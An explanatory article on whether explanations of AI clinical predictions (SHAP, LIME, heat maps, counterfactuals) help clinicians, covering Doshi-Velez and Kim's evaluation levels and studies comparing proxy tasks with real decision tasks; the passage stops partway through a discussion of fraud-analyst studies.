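# Do Explanations of AI Predictions Help Clinicians and Patients? Human-Grounded and Task-Grounded Evaluation

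## What is an explanation of a clinical prediction?

An explanation of a clinical prediction is information that accompanies a model's output and is meant to convey why the model gave that output. It may be a coloured patch on an X-ray, a short list of the laboratory values that raised a patient's risk score, or a paragraph of text. Researchers and software makers offer explanations in the hope that doctors and nurses will use a prediction better if they see the reasons behind it. Whether they do is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer partly because words such as "trust" and "interpretable" mean quite different things in different studies.

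### What the model outputs

A clinical prediction model takes facts about a patient, called predictors, and returns an estimate, most often a probability. Predictors can include age, blood pressure, scans and, as *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* notes, treatments the patient has already had. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting such models, distinguishes diagnostic models, which estimate the chance that a patient has a condition now, from prognostic models, which estimate the chance that something will happen later. Clinicians use the output to decide whether to order more tests, start a treatment or watch a patient more closely. The Framingham score for cardiovascular disease is a familiar example, and researchers publish thousands of new models every year.

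A traditional clinical prediction model is a regression equation, which a reader can work through by hand. Models built with newer machine-learning methods usually have no simple equation, and Collins and colleagues observe that sometimes even their predictors are unclear. Explanation methods are meant to make up for this.

One such model, the neural network COMPOSER, went live in two San Diego emergency departments in December 2022. It estimated each patient's risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next four hours. When the score crossed a threshold, a nurse who opened the patient's chart saw a warning and the model's top reasons for it (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*). The nurse could then record that there was no suspicion of infection, that treatment was under way,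 or that they would notify a doctor immediately.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a similar model gives a 41-year-old woman a sepsis risk of 32%. An additive method splits that figure into a baseline (the average prediction for a reference group of patients) and one contribution for each predictor.

| Component | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Baseline: average prediction for emergency patients | 8 |
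| Lactate, high | +15 |
| Blood pressure, low | +11 |
| Age, 41 | −2 |
| Prediction for this patient | 32 |

Arterial pressure and lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, are realistic predictors. Both are among the most influential features of the model in *Early prediction of sepsis in the ICU*.

The best-known additive method is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The calculation starts at the baseline, introduces the patient's values one at a time, and records how far the average prediction moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order. For example, introducing the high lactate first might raise the average prediction from 8% to 18%, a step of 10 points, while introducing it after the low blood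 pressure raises the prediction from 14% to 34%, a step of 20. The steps differ because, in this model, the combined effect of the two values is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Age lowers the prediction by 2 points whenever it is introduced. SHAP averages the steps over all possible orders, so lactate's contribution is 15 points. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive split meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the prediction, a missing feature contributes nothing, and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes to depend on it more.

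This sum is easy to misread. Suppose the doctor knows that the patient had a seizure half an hour ago, which raises lactate by itself, and so wants to disregard the lactate value. Subtracting lactate's 15 points from the 32% prediction leaves 17%, but the model's average prediction for someone of this age and blood pressure, with lactate unknown, is 12%. The 5-point difference arises because SHAP assigns to blood pressure half of the extra risk that the two abnormal values produce together.

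The explanation also depends on which baseline is chosen. If the reference group were intensive-care patients with an average risk of 40%, the explanation of the same 32% prediction would list mostly factors that lower the risk.

Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, warn that an attribution identifies a feature's contribution to the model's output but does not by itself identify a causal mechanism or an effective treatment. For example, the top features in *Early prediction of sepsis in the ICU* include mechanical ventilation and drugs that act on the blood vessels. Doctors give these treatments to very sick patients, which is presumably why they help to predict sepsis, but withholding them would not prevent it.

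### Forms of explanation

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is an older method related to SHAP. It makes many altered copies of a case, runs them through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The weighted sum approximates the model only for cases similar to that patient's. Lundberg and Lee place LIME in the same additive family as SHAP, but note that its usual settings break at least one of their conditions, so the listed weights may not add up to the prediction.

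For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, and *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes a common way to make one. The method applies to convolutional networks, image models in which each layer produces a stack of small grids that record where in the picture some pattern occurs. It measures how strongly the score for a given diagnosis responds to each grid in the last such layer, adds the grids together using those measurements as weights, sets negative values to zero, and enlarges the result to cover the image. The map is coarse (14 by 14 cells in two of the standard networks of the time) and shows which areas raised the score, but not how the network interpreted them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a dog photograph for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look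 essentially the same. Similarly, a bright patch over the lower left lung could accompany a prediction of either pneumonia or a collapsed lobe.

Other explanations compare the present case with earlier ones. A system can show the earlier patients whose scans are most similar, with their diagnoses. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a model with the comparison built in. The network matches parts of a new image with prototypical parts from its training and combines the evidence from these matches to classify the image.

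A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the model to give a different output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. For the sepsis patient, the explanation might be that if her lactate had been normal and everything else unchanged, her risk would have been below the 20% at which the alert fires. Giving such an explanation doesn't require describing how the model works internally or knowing what causes what. Many counterfactuals can be true of the same patient, so Wachter and colleagues advise considering which facts can change when choosing among them. For example, it is true but not useful that her score would have been higher if she were 70. Rule-based explanations,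 which *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) describes, instead list conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same, almost regardless of the remaining values.

Any of these explanations can be written as text. For example, a simple program could turn the sepsis table into a sentence. A language model can also write its own rationale, but that rationale is much less closely tied to the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that if a separate text generator learns from explanations written by people, its output will tend to sound right, but nothing guarantees that it matches what the prediction model did.

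### Interpretable by design, or explained afterwards

Most of the methods above are post hoc, meaning they explain a model after it has been trained. Rudin argues against this approach for high-stakes decisions. If an explanation matched the model everywhere, the original model would be unnecessary. An explanation of a black box must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a reader looking at a single case cannot tell whether it is one of them. An explanation can also reproduce the model's predictions well for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is a system that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation could closely match the system's predictions by citing race, which the system never uses.

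Rudin prefers models simple enough to read, such as a short list of rules or a sum with few terms. In reply to the usual objection that simple models predict less well, Rudin argues that the difference is often negligible for tabular data with meaningful variables, but concedes that images are harder. The prototype network of Chen and colleagues is one attempt at an interpretable model for images.

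The case for inherently interpretable models is strong but limited. Jacovi and Goldberg seem right to caution that inherent interpretability is a claim that has to be tested. Many researchers treated the attention weights in language models, which show how much each word counts at a given step, as a direct view of the model's reasoning until later work cast doubt on that. A model can also be open to inspection but too complex to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no one can take in a sum with hundreds of terms. Even when a nurse can easily read a score, it remains an open question whether seeing how it works improves the nurse's decisions.

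### Faithfulness, plausibility, trust and reliance

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to treat it as a matter of degree, since every simplification loses something. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to its reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was right.

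Clinicians can judge only an explanation's plausibility. A radiologist who sees the tumour highlighted on a heat map learns that the map agrees with their own reading, but not whether the network used the tumour to make its prediction. Finding that out requires testing the network, for instance by blanking out the highlighted area and checking whether the prediction changes.

*Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes two mistakes doctors may make when they judge a prediction by an unfaithful explanation. They may reject a correct prediction because the explanation method produced an implausible map. Or, if the developers chose the method because its maps looked good, they may accept a wrong prediction because the map is attractive. According to the paper, doctors need an explanation that looks sensible when the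 model is right and odd when it is wrong.

An explanation can improve decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier with a display that highlights random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the predictions with highlighted punctuation less convincing and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the classifier's computation. A faithful explanation may also fail to improve any decisions.

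Trust is the user's attitude towards the model, which studies usually measure by questionnaire. Ribeiro and colleagues separate trusting one prediction enough to act on it from trusting the model to behave reasonably in general. Reliance is a behaviour, the extent to which the model's advice changes the user's decisions. A user can easily have one without the other. A nurse may rate a sepsis model poorly and still call the doctor at every alert because the hospital requires it, while a consultant who praises the model in a survey may never change an order because of it.

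*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a review by Asan and colleagues for the view that trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible. The same holds for reliance. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right, or better than the clinician's own judgment, and not otherwise. Over-reliance, or automation bias, means following the model when it is wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* contrasts this with under-reliance, in which clinicians discount advice that would have helped. An explanation that only made every prediction more persuasive would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. Which effect mattered more would depend on how often the model was wrong and how serious its errors were.

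### From prediction to patient

An explanation can help a patient only through a chain of events. The model makes a prediction, a clinician forms a belief, the belief leads to a decision, someone acts on the decision, and the course of the patient's illness changes. If the prediction stays the same, the explanation can affect this chain only by influencing the clinician's belief. Its added effect is the difference between showing the prediction with the explanation and showing the prediction alone.

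The doctor of the woman with the 32% risk had put her chance of sepsis at 15%, and raises it to 25% on seeing the alert. The explanation then shows how much of the score comes from lactate. The doctor knows about her seizure, which is not in the database, and goes back to 15%. An explanation ought to help in a case like this, and Rudin makes the related point that a black box gives its user little idea how to combine a score with outside information. But if the doctor gives antibiotics to anyone above 10%, the explanation does not change the decision. Even a different decision might not have changed her outcome, because the pharmacy might have taken three hours to send the drug, or the drug might not have worked against the infection.

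The same problem arose earlier with diagnostic tests. In 1991 Fryback and Thornbury proposed six levels for judging medical imaging, which *Artificial intelligence in radiology* has since adapted to AI products. The first two levels are technical quality and diagnostic accuracy. The third, as *Clinical utility of genomic sequencing* describes it, includes whether a test changes the clinician's estimate of the probability of a disease. The last three are changes in treatment, patient outcomes, and costs and benefits to society. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, Fryback and Thornbury held that each level is necessary but none is sufficient alone.

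Success at one link does not establish success at the next. *Defining the clinical pathway in cochrane diagnostic test accuracy reviews* gives the example of a test with 99% accuracy for a disease that has no effective treatment. In *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) say that accurate predictions do not guarantee better decisions, and that changing what doctors do may not be enough to improve what happens to patients. According to *Health technology assessment of diagnostic tests*, the bodies that advise health systems on new tests ask for evidence that a test changes how patients are managed and that this change improves their health. Evaluations of explanations vary in how much of the chain they include. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017) describe three levels of evaluation, and the one that involves no people stops before the clinician's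 belief.

*From algorithms to action* describes a further hazard of prediction models, which is that they learn what happened to patients under past treatment practices. If doctors have always treated some group aggressively, and so kept most of its members alive, an accurate model will score that group as low-risk, and a doctor who withholds treatment because of the score will do harm. A faithful explanation would correctly list group membership as a reason for the low score, but only a clinician who knew how those patients had been treated would see the danger.

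## How do Doshi-Velez and Kim classify tests of explanations?

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort tests of explanations by who takes part and how closely their task resembles the real one. The paper is a proposal and contains no experiments. At the time, researchers usually supported claims that a model was interpretable in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application, or in a simplified version of one, and inferred that people could interpret it. Others declared a whole class of models interpretable, such as lists of rules or sums with few terms, and then looked for the most accurate model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches were reasonable up to a point but relied on "you'll know it when you see it". With that standard, researchers can't tell whether all the models in a class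 are equally interpretable, or whether a model with few features is easier to understand than one with few prototypes.

### Interpretability and incompleteness

The paper follows a dictionary in defining interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". Interpretability therefore depends on the reader. An intensive-care nurse may understand a list of laboratory values that means nothing to the patient. The definition does not mention faithfulness, so an explanation could be understandable and still misdescribe the model. The paper does not formally define "explanation" and proposes experiments to find out which explanations work.

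Doshi-Velez and Kim say the need for explanation arises from what they call incompleteness, which means that the developers could not put everything that matters into the formal statement of the problem. They think some systems don't need explanations, such as ad servers, postcode sorters and aircraft collision avoidance systems. In these cases, either mistakes have no serious consequences, or people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it.

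Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which engineers can calculate and take into account. Examples of uncertainty include the possible error in an estimate of a missile's position and the extra variance that comes from training a model on a small dataset. Incompleteness produces a bias that nobody can calculate, because the calculation leaves out a relevant consideration.

The paper's medical example is a system that optimises a patient's cholesterol without considering how likely the patient is to keep to the treatment. Suppose the system recommends a drug and predicts that it will lower cholesterol by 30%, give or take 5. That margin is uncertainty, which more data would reduce. If a third of patients give up the drug because it makes their muscles ache, that is a different kind of problem, which more data on patients who stayed on the drug would not reveal. An explanation that listed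 only cholesterol readings and doses might prompt a doctor to notice that the system had ignored side effects.

The paper lists other sources of incompleteness. Nobody can write down every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a notion of fairness may be too abstract to encode fully. Two goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may also conflict in ways that people have to resolve case by case. Incompleteness also arises when a model scores a group of patients as low-risk because doctors have always treated them aggressively. The developers wanted to predict the risk without treatment but had data only on the risk with it.

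This is a good argument for why an explanation could help, but it doesn't show that explanations do. A list of contributions shows what the model used, and the reader has to notice what is missing. The doctor in the sepsis example could discount the high lactate only because she already knew about the seizure. Researchers have to test whether real users spot such gaps.

### The three levels

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Cost | When it suits |
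|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-grounded | Intended users, such as doctors | The real task, or a simpler or partial version of it | High: experts' time and careful design | The claim concerns a particular application |
| Human-grounded | Often lay people | A simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one | Moderate: participants are cheaper and easier to find | The question is general, such as which explanations people grasp under time pressure |
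| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A computer scores a formal proxy, such as sparsity | Low: no recruitment or ethics approval | Tests on people have already validated the proxy, the method is immature, or a human experiment would be unethical |

Doshi-Velez and Kim call the top level "application-grounded". "Task-grounded" means the same thing, but "application" can wrongly suggest that the software must already be in use. Other writers have renamed or merged the levels. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) call the bottom level "proxy evaluation" in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) has only two classes, human-grounded and "functionality-grounded", so an experiment with surgeons would count as human-grounded.

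Tests at the top level measure how well people do the task with the explanation. For a tool that gives homework hints, the measure is the student's score on a later test, and for a diagnostic tool it is how good the doctor's diagnoses are. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard good performance as strong evidence because the experiment directly tests what the system is for.

They also ask for a baseline that measures how well explanations produced by people help other people with the same task. In the sepsis case, an experienced nurse could read the chart and write two lines on why the patient might be septic. Researchers could then compare doctors who read the nurse's note, doctors who read the list of contributions, and doctors who saw only the score. If neither explanation helped, the task probably left little room for any explanation to help. If only the nurse's note helped, the problem would be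 the computed explanation. The nurse would have to work from the same data as the model, because a note that mentioned the seizure would help by adding a fact rather than by explaining the score.

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration propose four criteria for explanations in medical devices. Three can be tested without users, which places them at the bottom level: consistency (similar images should get similar explanations), plausibility (the explanation should match the known answer) and fidelity, their word for faithfulness. The fourth, usefulness, is the explanation's effect on how well people perform the task.

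Lago and colleagues illustrated the first three criteria with two heat-map methods on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion. The heat maps changed noticeably when the researchers varied the X-ray dose or rotated the image, even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. One method, Ablation CAM, located the lesions much better than the other. A developer could use results like these to discard a poor method before taking up any radiologist's time, but the results don't measure whether a radiologist would find more cancers with the better heat maps.

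Doshi-Velez and Kim say that tests of this kind should be used only after someone has shown with human participants that the proxy is a good one. For example, a method that produces shorter explanations than other methods is an improvement only if shorter explanations are better for the people who read them.

### Three human-grounded tests on one prediction

The paper suggests three experiments for the middle level. All three can use the woman from the sepsis example, whose predicted risk of 32% is above the 20% alert threshold.

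In **binary forced choice**, participants see two explanations of the same prediction and choose the better one. One might be the list of contributions, and the other a statement that the alert would not have fired if her lactate had been normal. The result is the percentage of participants who prefer each. The test is quick, but it measures only plausibility, so participants may well prefer a neat explanation that is wrong.

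In **forward simulation**, participants see the patient's values and an explanation, then predict the model's output. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even if the model is wrong about the patient. For this woman, the question could be whether the alert fires, and the correct answer is yes.

The list of contributions makes that question trivial, because anyone can add 15 for lactate and 11 for blood pressure to the baseline of 8, subtract 2 for age, and get 32. Hase and Bansal (2020) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Their participants first studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output for the same new cases again. Any improvement suggests that the explanations taught them something general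 about the model, although practice could account for part of it.

The experimenters also had to stop participants from doing well just by guessing the true answer. If a sepsis model is usually right, a doctor who ignores the model and judges which patients have sepsis will predict most of its outputs correctly.

Forward simulation can also penalise good clinical judgment. A doctor who knows about the seizure and thinks sepsis is unlikely must still answer that the alert fires to be marked correct. The test measures knowledge of the model, which may not be associated with better decisions about patients.

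In **counterfactual simulation**, participants see the values, the explanation and the output, and say what would need to change for the model to give a different output. Here they might have to say which single value, if normal, would have prevented the alert. A participant with the list of contributions would probably subtract them from 32 one at a time. Subtracting lactate's 15 points leaves 17, which is below the threshold, but subtracting blood pressure's 11 leaves 21, which would still trigger the alert. The participant would correctly choose lactate.

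That conclusion is wrong because subtracting a SHAP contribution does not remove a value's full effect when two values interact. The model's average prediction is 16% when it is given the woman's age and lactate but not her blood pressure, and a normal blood pressure would presumably bring the score to that level or lower. Forward simulation would not have exposed this misunderstanding, since the contributions add up to the right total.

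The choice of test can therefore favour one form of explanation over another. Contributions reveal the answer in forward simulation, and a counterfactual explanation reveals at least part of the answer in counterfactual simulation. Researchers also use the term "counterfactual simulation" for slightly different tasks. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), participants change a value themselves to obtain a different prediction, which is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 description. Hase and Bansal instead made the change and asked participants what the model would then predict.

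### Links between the levels

Doshi-Velez and Kim intended the three levels to be connected. They wanted real tasks to determine what the simplified tasks should look like, and formal proxies to reflect how well a method performs in practice. Experiments are needed to show whether results at different levels agree, but the paper describes a way to look for the connections.

Imagine a table with a row for each real task and a column for each explanation method. Each cell records how well people performed the task with that method. One cell in the paper's example would show how much a decision tree fewer than four levels deep helps doctors to identify pneumonia in US patients under 30. A standard technique called matrix factorisation could then look for a few hidden factors that account for the pattern in the table. With two factors, the model is

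performance of method *j* on task *i* ≈ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ + *c*ᵢ*d*ⱼ

where *a* and *c* describe the task, and *b* and *d* describe the method. For example, *a* might be high for tasks that people must do quickly, and *b* might be high for explanations that people can read quickly. Film services use the same idea to predict what someone will think of a film they haven't seen.

In principle, researchers could fill in part of the table and estimate the rest. Twenty tasks and ten methods make 200 cells, each of which requires an experiment with real users, but two factors need only 60 numbers, two for each task and two for each method. This works only if tasks have a few needs in common, which the paper offers as a hypothesis. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that the table would be expensive and suggest using public collections of test problems to fill it, including clinical cases in which the doctor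 has information about the patient that the model lacks.

They also guess what the hidden factors might be. One task-related factor is whether the user needs to understand a single decision (a local explanation) or the model's general patterns (a global one). Another is how much time the user has. A doctor at the bedside has little, while a scientist studying a large biological dataset may have days. Preventing a medical error at the bedside might therefore have more in common with moderating social media posts than with medical research, because both involve a fairly quick decision about one case. A third factor is the user's expertise, since experts may prefer a larger explanation that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one. The last is which part of the problem is incomplete, and how badly.

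The paper describes explanation methods in terms of "cognitive chunks", pieces of information that the reader handles as one item. A chunk could be a raw measurement, a prototype or a broader concept such as "neurological disorder", which covers many separate diagnoses. Explanations differ in what their chunks are, how many there are, whether they build on one another, how they combine, and whether they convey uncertainty. The sepsis explanation has three chunks, each a single fact about the patient, and combines them by addition.

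Later experiments varied some of these properties. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), participants saw an input, an explanation and an output, and judged whether the output was consistent with the other two. The explanations ran from two to ten lines, introduced one to five new concepts, and repeated terms to varying degrees. Some participants worked on recipes, and others on a clinical version with symptoms and drugs. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) describes a follow-up that added simulation and counterfactual questions. These experiments are human-grounded even in the clinical version, which gave participants a dictionary of drug names and categories so that they would not need to know them already.

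The paper's main practical rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. Researchers who claim that an explanation helps doctors diagnose pneumonia should test it on doctors diagnosing pneumonia. Researchers who claim only to have found a faster way to produce sparse models can stop at a functionally-grounded test. Such a test is acceptable for that claim, but it isn't enough to show that clinicians will make better decisions.

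### Hard cases

A test in which crowd workers predict a model's output is human-grounded, even if the cases come from real medical records. This is because the workers don't diagnose patients as part of their job, and people rarely have to predict a model's output in any job.

Studies in which radiologists read archived X-rays are harder to classify. The radiologists are the intended users and make the kind of judgment they make at work, but no patient is waiting for the result. Doshi-Velez and Kim explicitly include experts on "a simpler or partial task" at the top level, as a way to shorten experiments and attract more volunteers. The paper's conclusion is less clear, because it describes an experiment on a closely related task as human-grounded. The most sensible reading is that a study is task-grounded if experts do part of their own work, and human-grounded if lay people do something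 similar.

Other researchers place the boundary between human-grounded and application-grounded tests differently. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, list simulated drug prescribing among human-grounded experiments. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, reserve the top level, application-grounded evaluation, for tests with experts in the setting where the system will be used. They ask for a real task, real data, real users and a design that can isolate the effect of the explanation. Yet they count as application-grounded a study in which five anaesthetists judged the risk of low blood oxygen from recordings of past operations, so they seem to accept archived cases. They object that the study compared anaesthetists who had both predictions and explanations with anaesthetists who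 had neither, so it provides no evidence about what the explanations added, even though it is application-grounded.

Brown and colleagues studied experts but did not ask them to make a clinical decision, such as choosing a treatment or deciding whom to see first. They showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic patients and told them that the model had flagged each one as at high risk of deterioration. The participants ranked the five features they thought most important, looked at three types of explanation, revised their rankings if they wished, and rated their trust and understanding. These participants fit the top level, but their task looks more like a human-grounded one. The same problem arises with interviews, which *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study with cardiovascular professionals, recommends as a flexible way to learn what users think of explanations. An interview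 can reveal why a cardiologist finds an explanation confusing, but it does not measure performance on the task.

Language models now also take the place of participants. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes counterfactual simulation in which both people and language models predict a model's behavior, and compares their accuracy with and without explanations. When a language model makes the predictions, the test is functionally-grounded under the 2017 definitions because no human takes part. Jesus and colleagues also classify tests with simulated users as functionally-grounded.

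The rule that lay participants make a test lower-level doesn't always hold for patients, who may be the explanation's intended users. Gambetti and colleagues advise against human-grounded evaluation in medicine because lay people can perform it. That advice is sound if the explanation is for a surgeon and the study is meant to justify using the explanation. But if the explanation is for people with diabetes, a test of whether it helps them manage their own care is task-grounded.

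The term "task-grounded" indicates who took part in a test and roughly what they did, but not whether any patient was better off. A trial on a live ward is task-grounded because real staff are caring for real patients, but the researchers might record only whether nurses responded to an alert or how soon a patient received antibiotics. The 2017 paper does not require them to measure more, and its own medical example ends with the doctor's diagnosis. A reader study in which heat maps made radiologists more accurate would be in the same category as a trial in which explanations reduced deaths, although the two are several levels apart in Fryback and Thornbury's scheme for medical imaging.

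### How often researchers use each level

In recent counts, most research on explanations involves no human participants, though the numbers differ. None of these counts uses exactly the three levels that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness, which is usually a functionally-grounded test. A language model classified the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' in 88% of a sample of 25. The count excludes human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

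Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers on explainable AI for terms that suggested human testing, then read the 253 papers that matched. Of these, 128 reported a human evaluation, which is 0.7% of the total. The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search looked for "human" or "user" shortly before words such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study". It would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study with radiologists". Suh and colleagues also cite an earlier review of 300 conference papers that found evaluations with users in one paper out of five. For machine-learning research, a share between a tenth and a fifth seems more believable than 1%.

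They then read the 253 papers more closely and removed 16 that were off topic. Of the rest, 46% had no human evaluation, even though their titles or abstracts contained terms related to human testing. Some authors argued that their method was explainable by design and needed no test. Many of the papers that did involve people used college students, and some asked participants little more than whether they thought the output was explainable.

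Medical research involves intended users more often, but the available figures come from selected groups of papers. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, searched for evaluations with users, yet 84 of the 274 healthcare papers they checked in full had none. Of the 82 studies they kept, 75 mainly involved people with medical training. That share is high partly because the reviewers had excluded 18 papers whose participants lacked relevant knowledge. Only three of the studies examined how people with a particular health condition responded to explanations. The review also excluded explanations written by people, so we can't tell from it how often researchers have used the baseline that Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for.

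*Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* reports that clinicians or other experts reviewed the explanations in 28 of 61 studies. Sixteen of the 61 included a reader study, in which people assessed cases or model outputs in a structured way.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found 51 studies across medical imaging in which health professionals evaluated explanations. It excluded another 90 papers after a full reading because no health professional had done so. In some of the 51 studies, clinicians only rated the explanations, for instance by scoring how useful a heat map was, with no comparison. Others compared clinicians' performance with and without explainable AI.

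## Do results on simplified tasks carry over to real ones?

Results on simplified tasks don't reliably carry over to real ones, although few experiments have tested this directly. Most of the evidence comes from studies of food photographs, online purchases and puzzles rather than patients. Whether results carry over matters to a hospital choosing between two explanations, because the only comparison available may be one in which lay people guessed a model's output.

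### Predicting the AI's answer or giving one's own

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested the same two forms of explanation on both kinds of task. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food, and for each the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI also answered. The researchers set it to be wrong on six plates, making it 75% accurate.

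One form of explanation showed four other plates that the AI had classed as similar, and participants had to work out what they had in common. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Either could expose a mistake. For example, the plates looked wrong when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the ingredient list was wrong when it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

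In the prediction task, 183 online workers saw the photograph, the true fat content and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. This is forward simulation, a standard human-grounded test. In the decision task, 102 workers judged the food themselves. Of these, 18 had no AI help, 19 saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with an explanation, half the time in each form.

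| | Example plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction task** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Workers who preferred this form | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions, all plates | 64% | 64% |
| Correct predictions when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| **Decision task** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Workers who preferred this form | 37% | 63% |
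| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Workers who predicted the AI's answers preferred the example plates, while those who judged the food preferred the ingredient lists. Yet those who judged the food were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with the lists than with the plates. Scores on the prediction task did not reveal this difference, because they were about the same for both forms, even when the explanation was wrong. Workers on the prediction task did prefer the form that exposed errors better, but with only two forms to choose from, that could easily be luck.

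Explanations improved decisions overall. Workers were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its recommendation alone, and 74% with a recommendation and an explanation. The 6-point gain from adding an explanation is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 implies, because only 19 people saw the recommendation alone and the statistical test treated 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and report the same main results.

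Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks gave different results because people paid different amounts of attention to the explanations. Someone who has to predict the AI's answer will study the explanation, since it is the obvious clue, but someone judging a plate of food can glance at it, or skip it and accept the recommendation. People tend to avoid mental effort when they can, even in medical diagnosis. Workers in the prediction task rated the ingredient lists as more demanding than the example plates, so the researchers suspect that workers in the decision task avoided the effort by over-relying on the AI.

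A third study fits this account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the same food decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the example plates, which matches the results from the prediction task rather than those from the decision task they were doing. Talking about the explanations probably made them pay more attention to them. If so, a hospital that tests a display by asking doctors to think aloud may misjudge how they will use it on a busy shift.

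The attention account is plausible but unproven, because the researchers did not report how long anyone spent on the explanations. The prediction task also did not strictly force people to use them. The true fat content was on the screen and the AI was right on 75% of plates, so a worker who ignored the explanation and always gave the true answer would have scored about 75%. The actual average was 64%, so workers evidently did use the explanations, and many would have scored higher by ignoring them.

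### Two studies with the same fraud analysts

Two studies of fraud detection are the clearest test of how much the details of an experiment matter, because they changed those details but kept the job and the people the same. In both, three professional fraud analysts reviewed real purchases from a large online retailer. The retailer's model gives each purchase a risk score. The system automatically approves purchases with low scores and declines those with high scores, and people review the rest.

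In the first study, by Jesus and colleagues, half of the purchases were fraudulent, and the analysts could only accept or decline. In the first stage they saw only the purchase data, in the second they also saw the model's score, and in the third they also saw an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, according to SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter (a similar method for models built from decision trees).

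The analysts' accuracy fell from 62% with the data alone to 51% with the score, then rose to 57–60% with an explanation. Explanations therefore seemed to improve accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points over the score alone, but this gain was not statistically significant, even at the study's lenient 10% threshold. The analysts were most accurate without the model's help. Amarasinghe and colleagues, who ran the second study, describe the gain from explanations as significant, but Jesus and colleagues do not.

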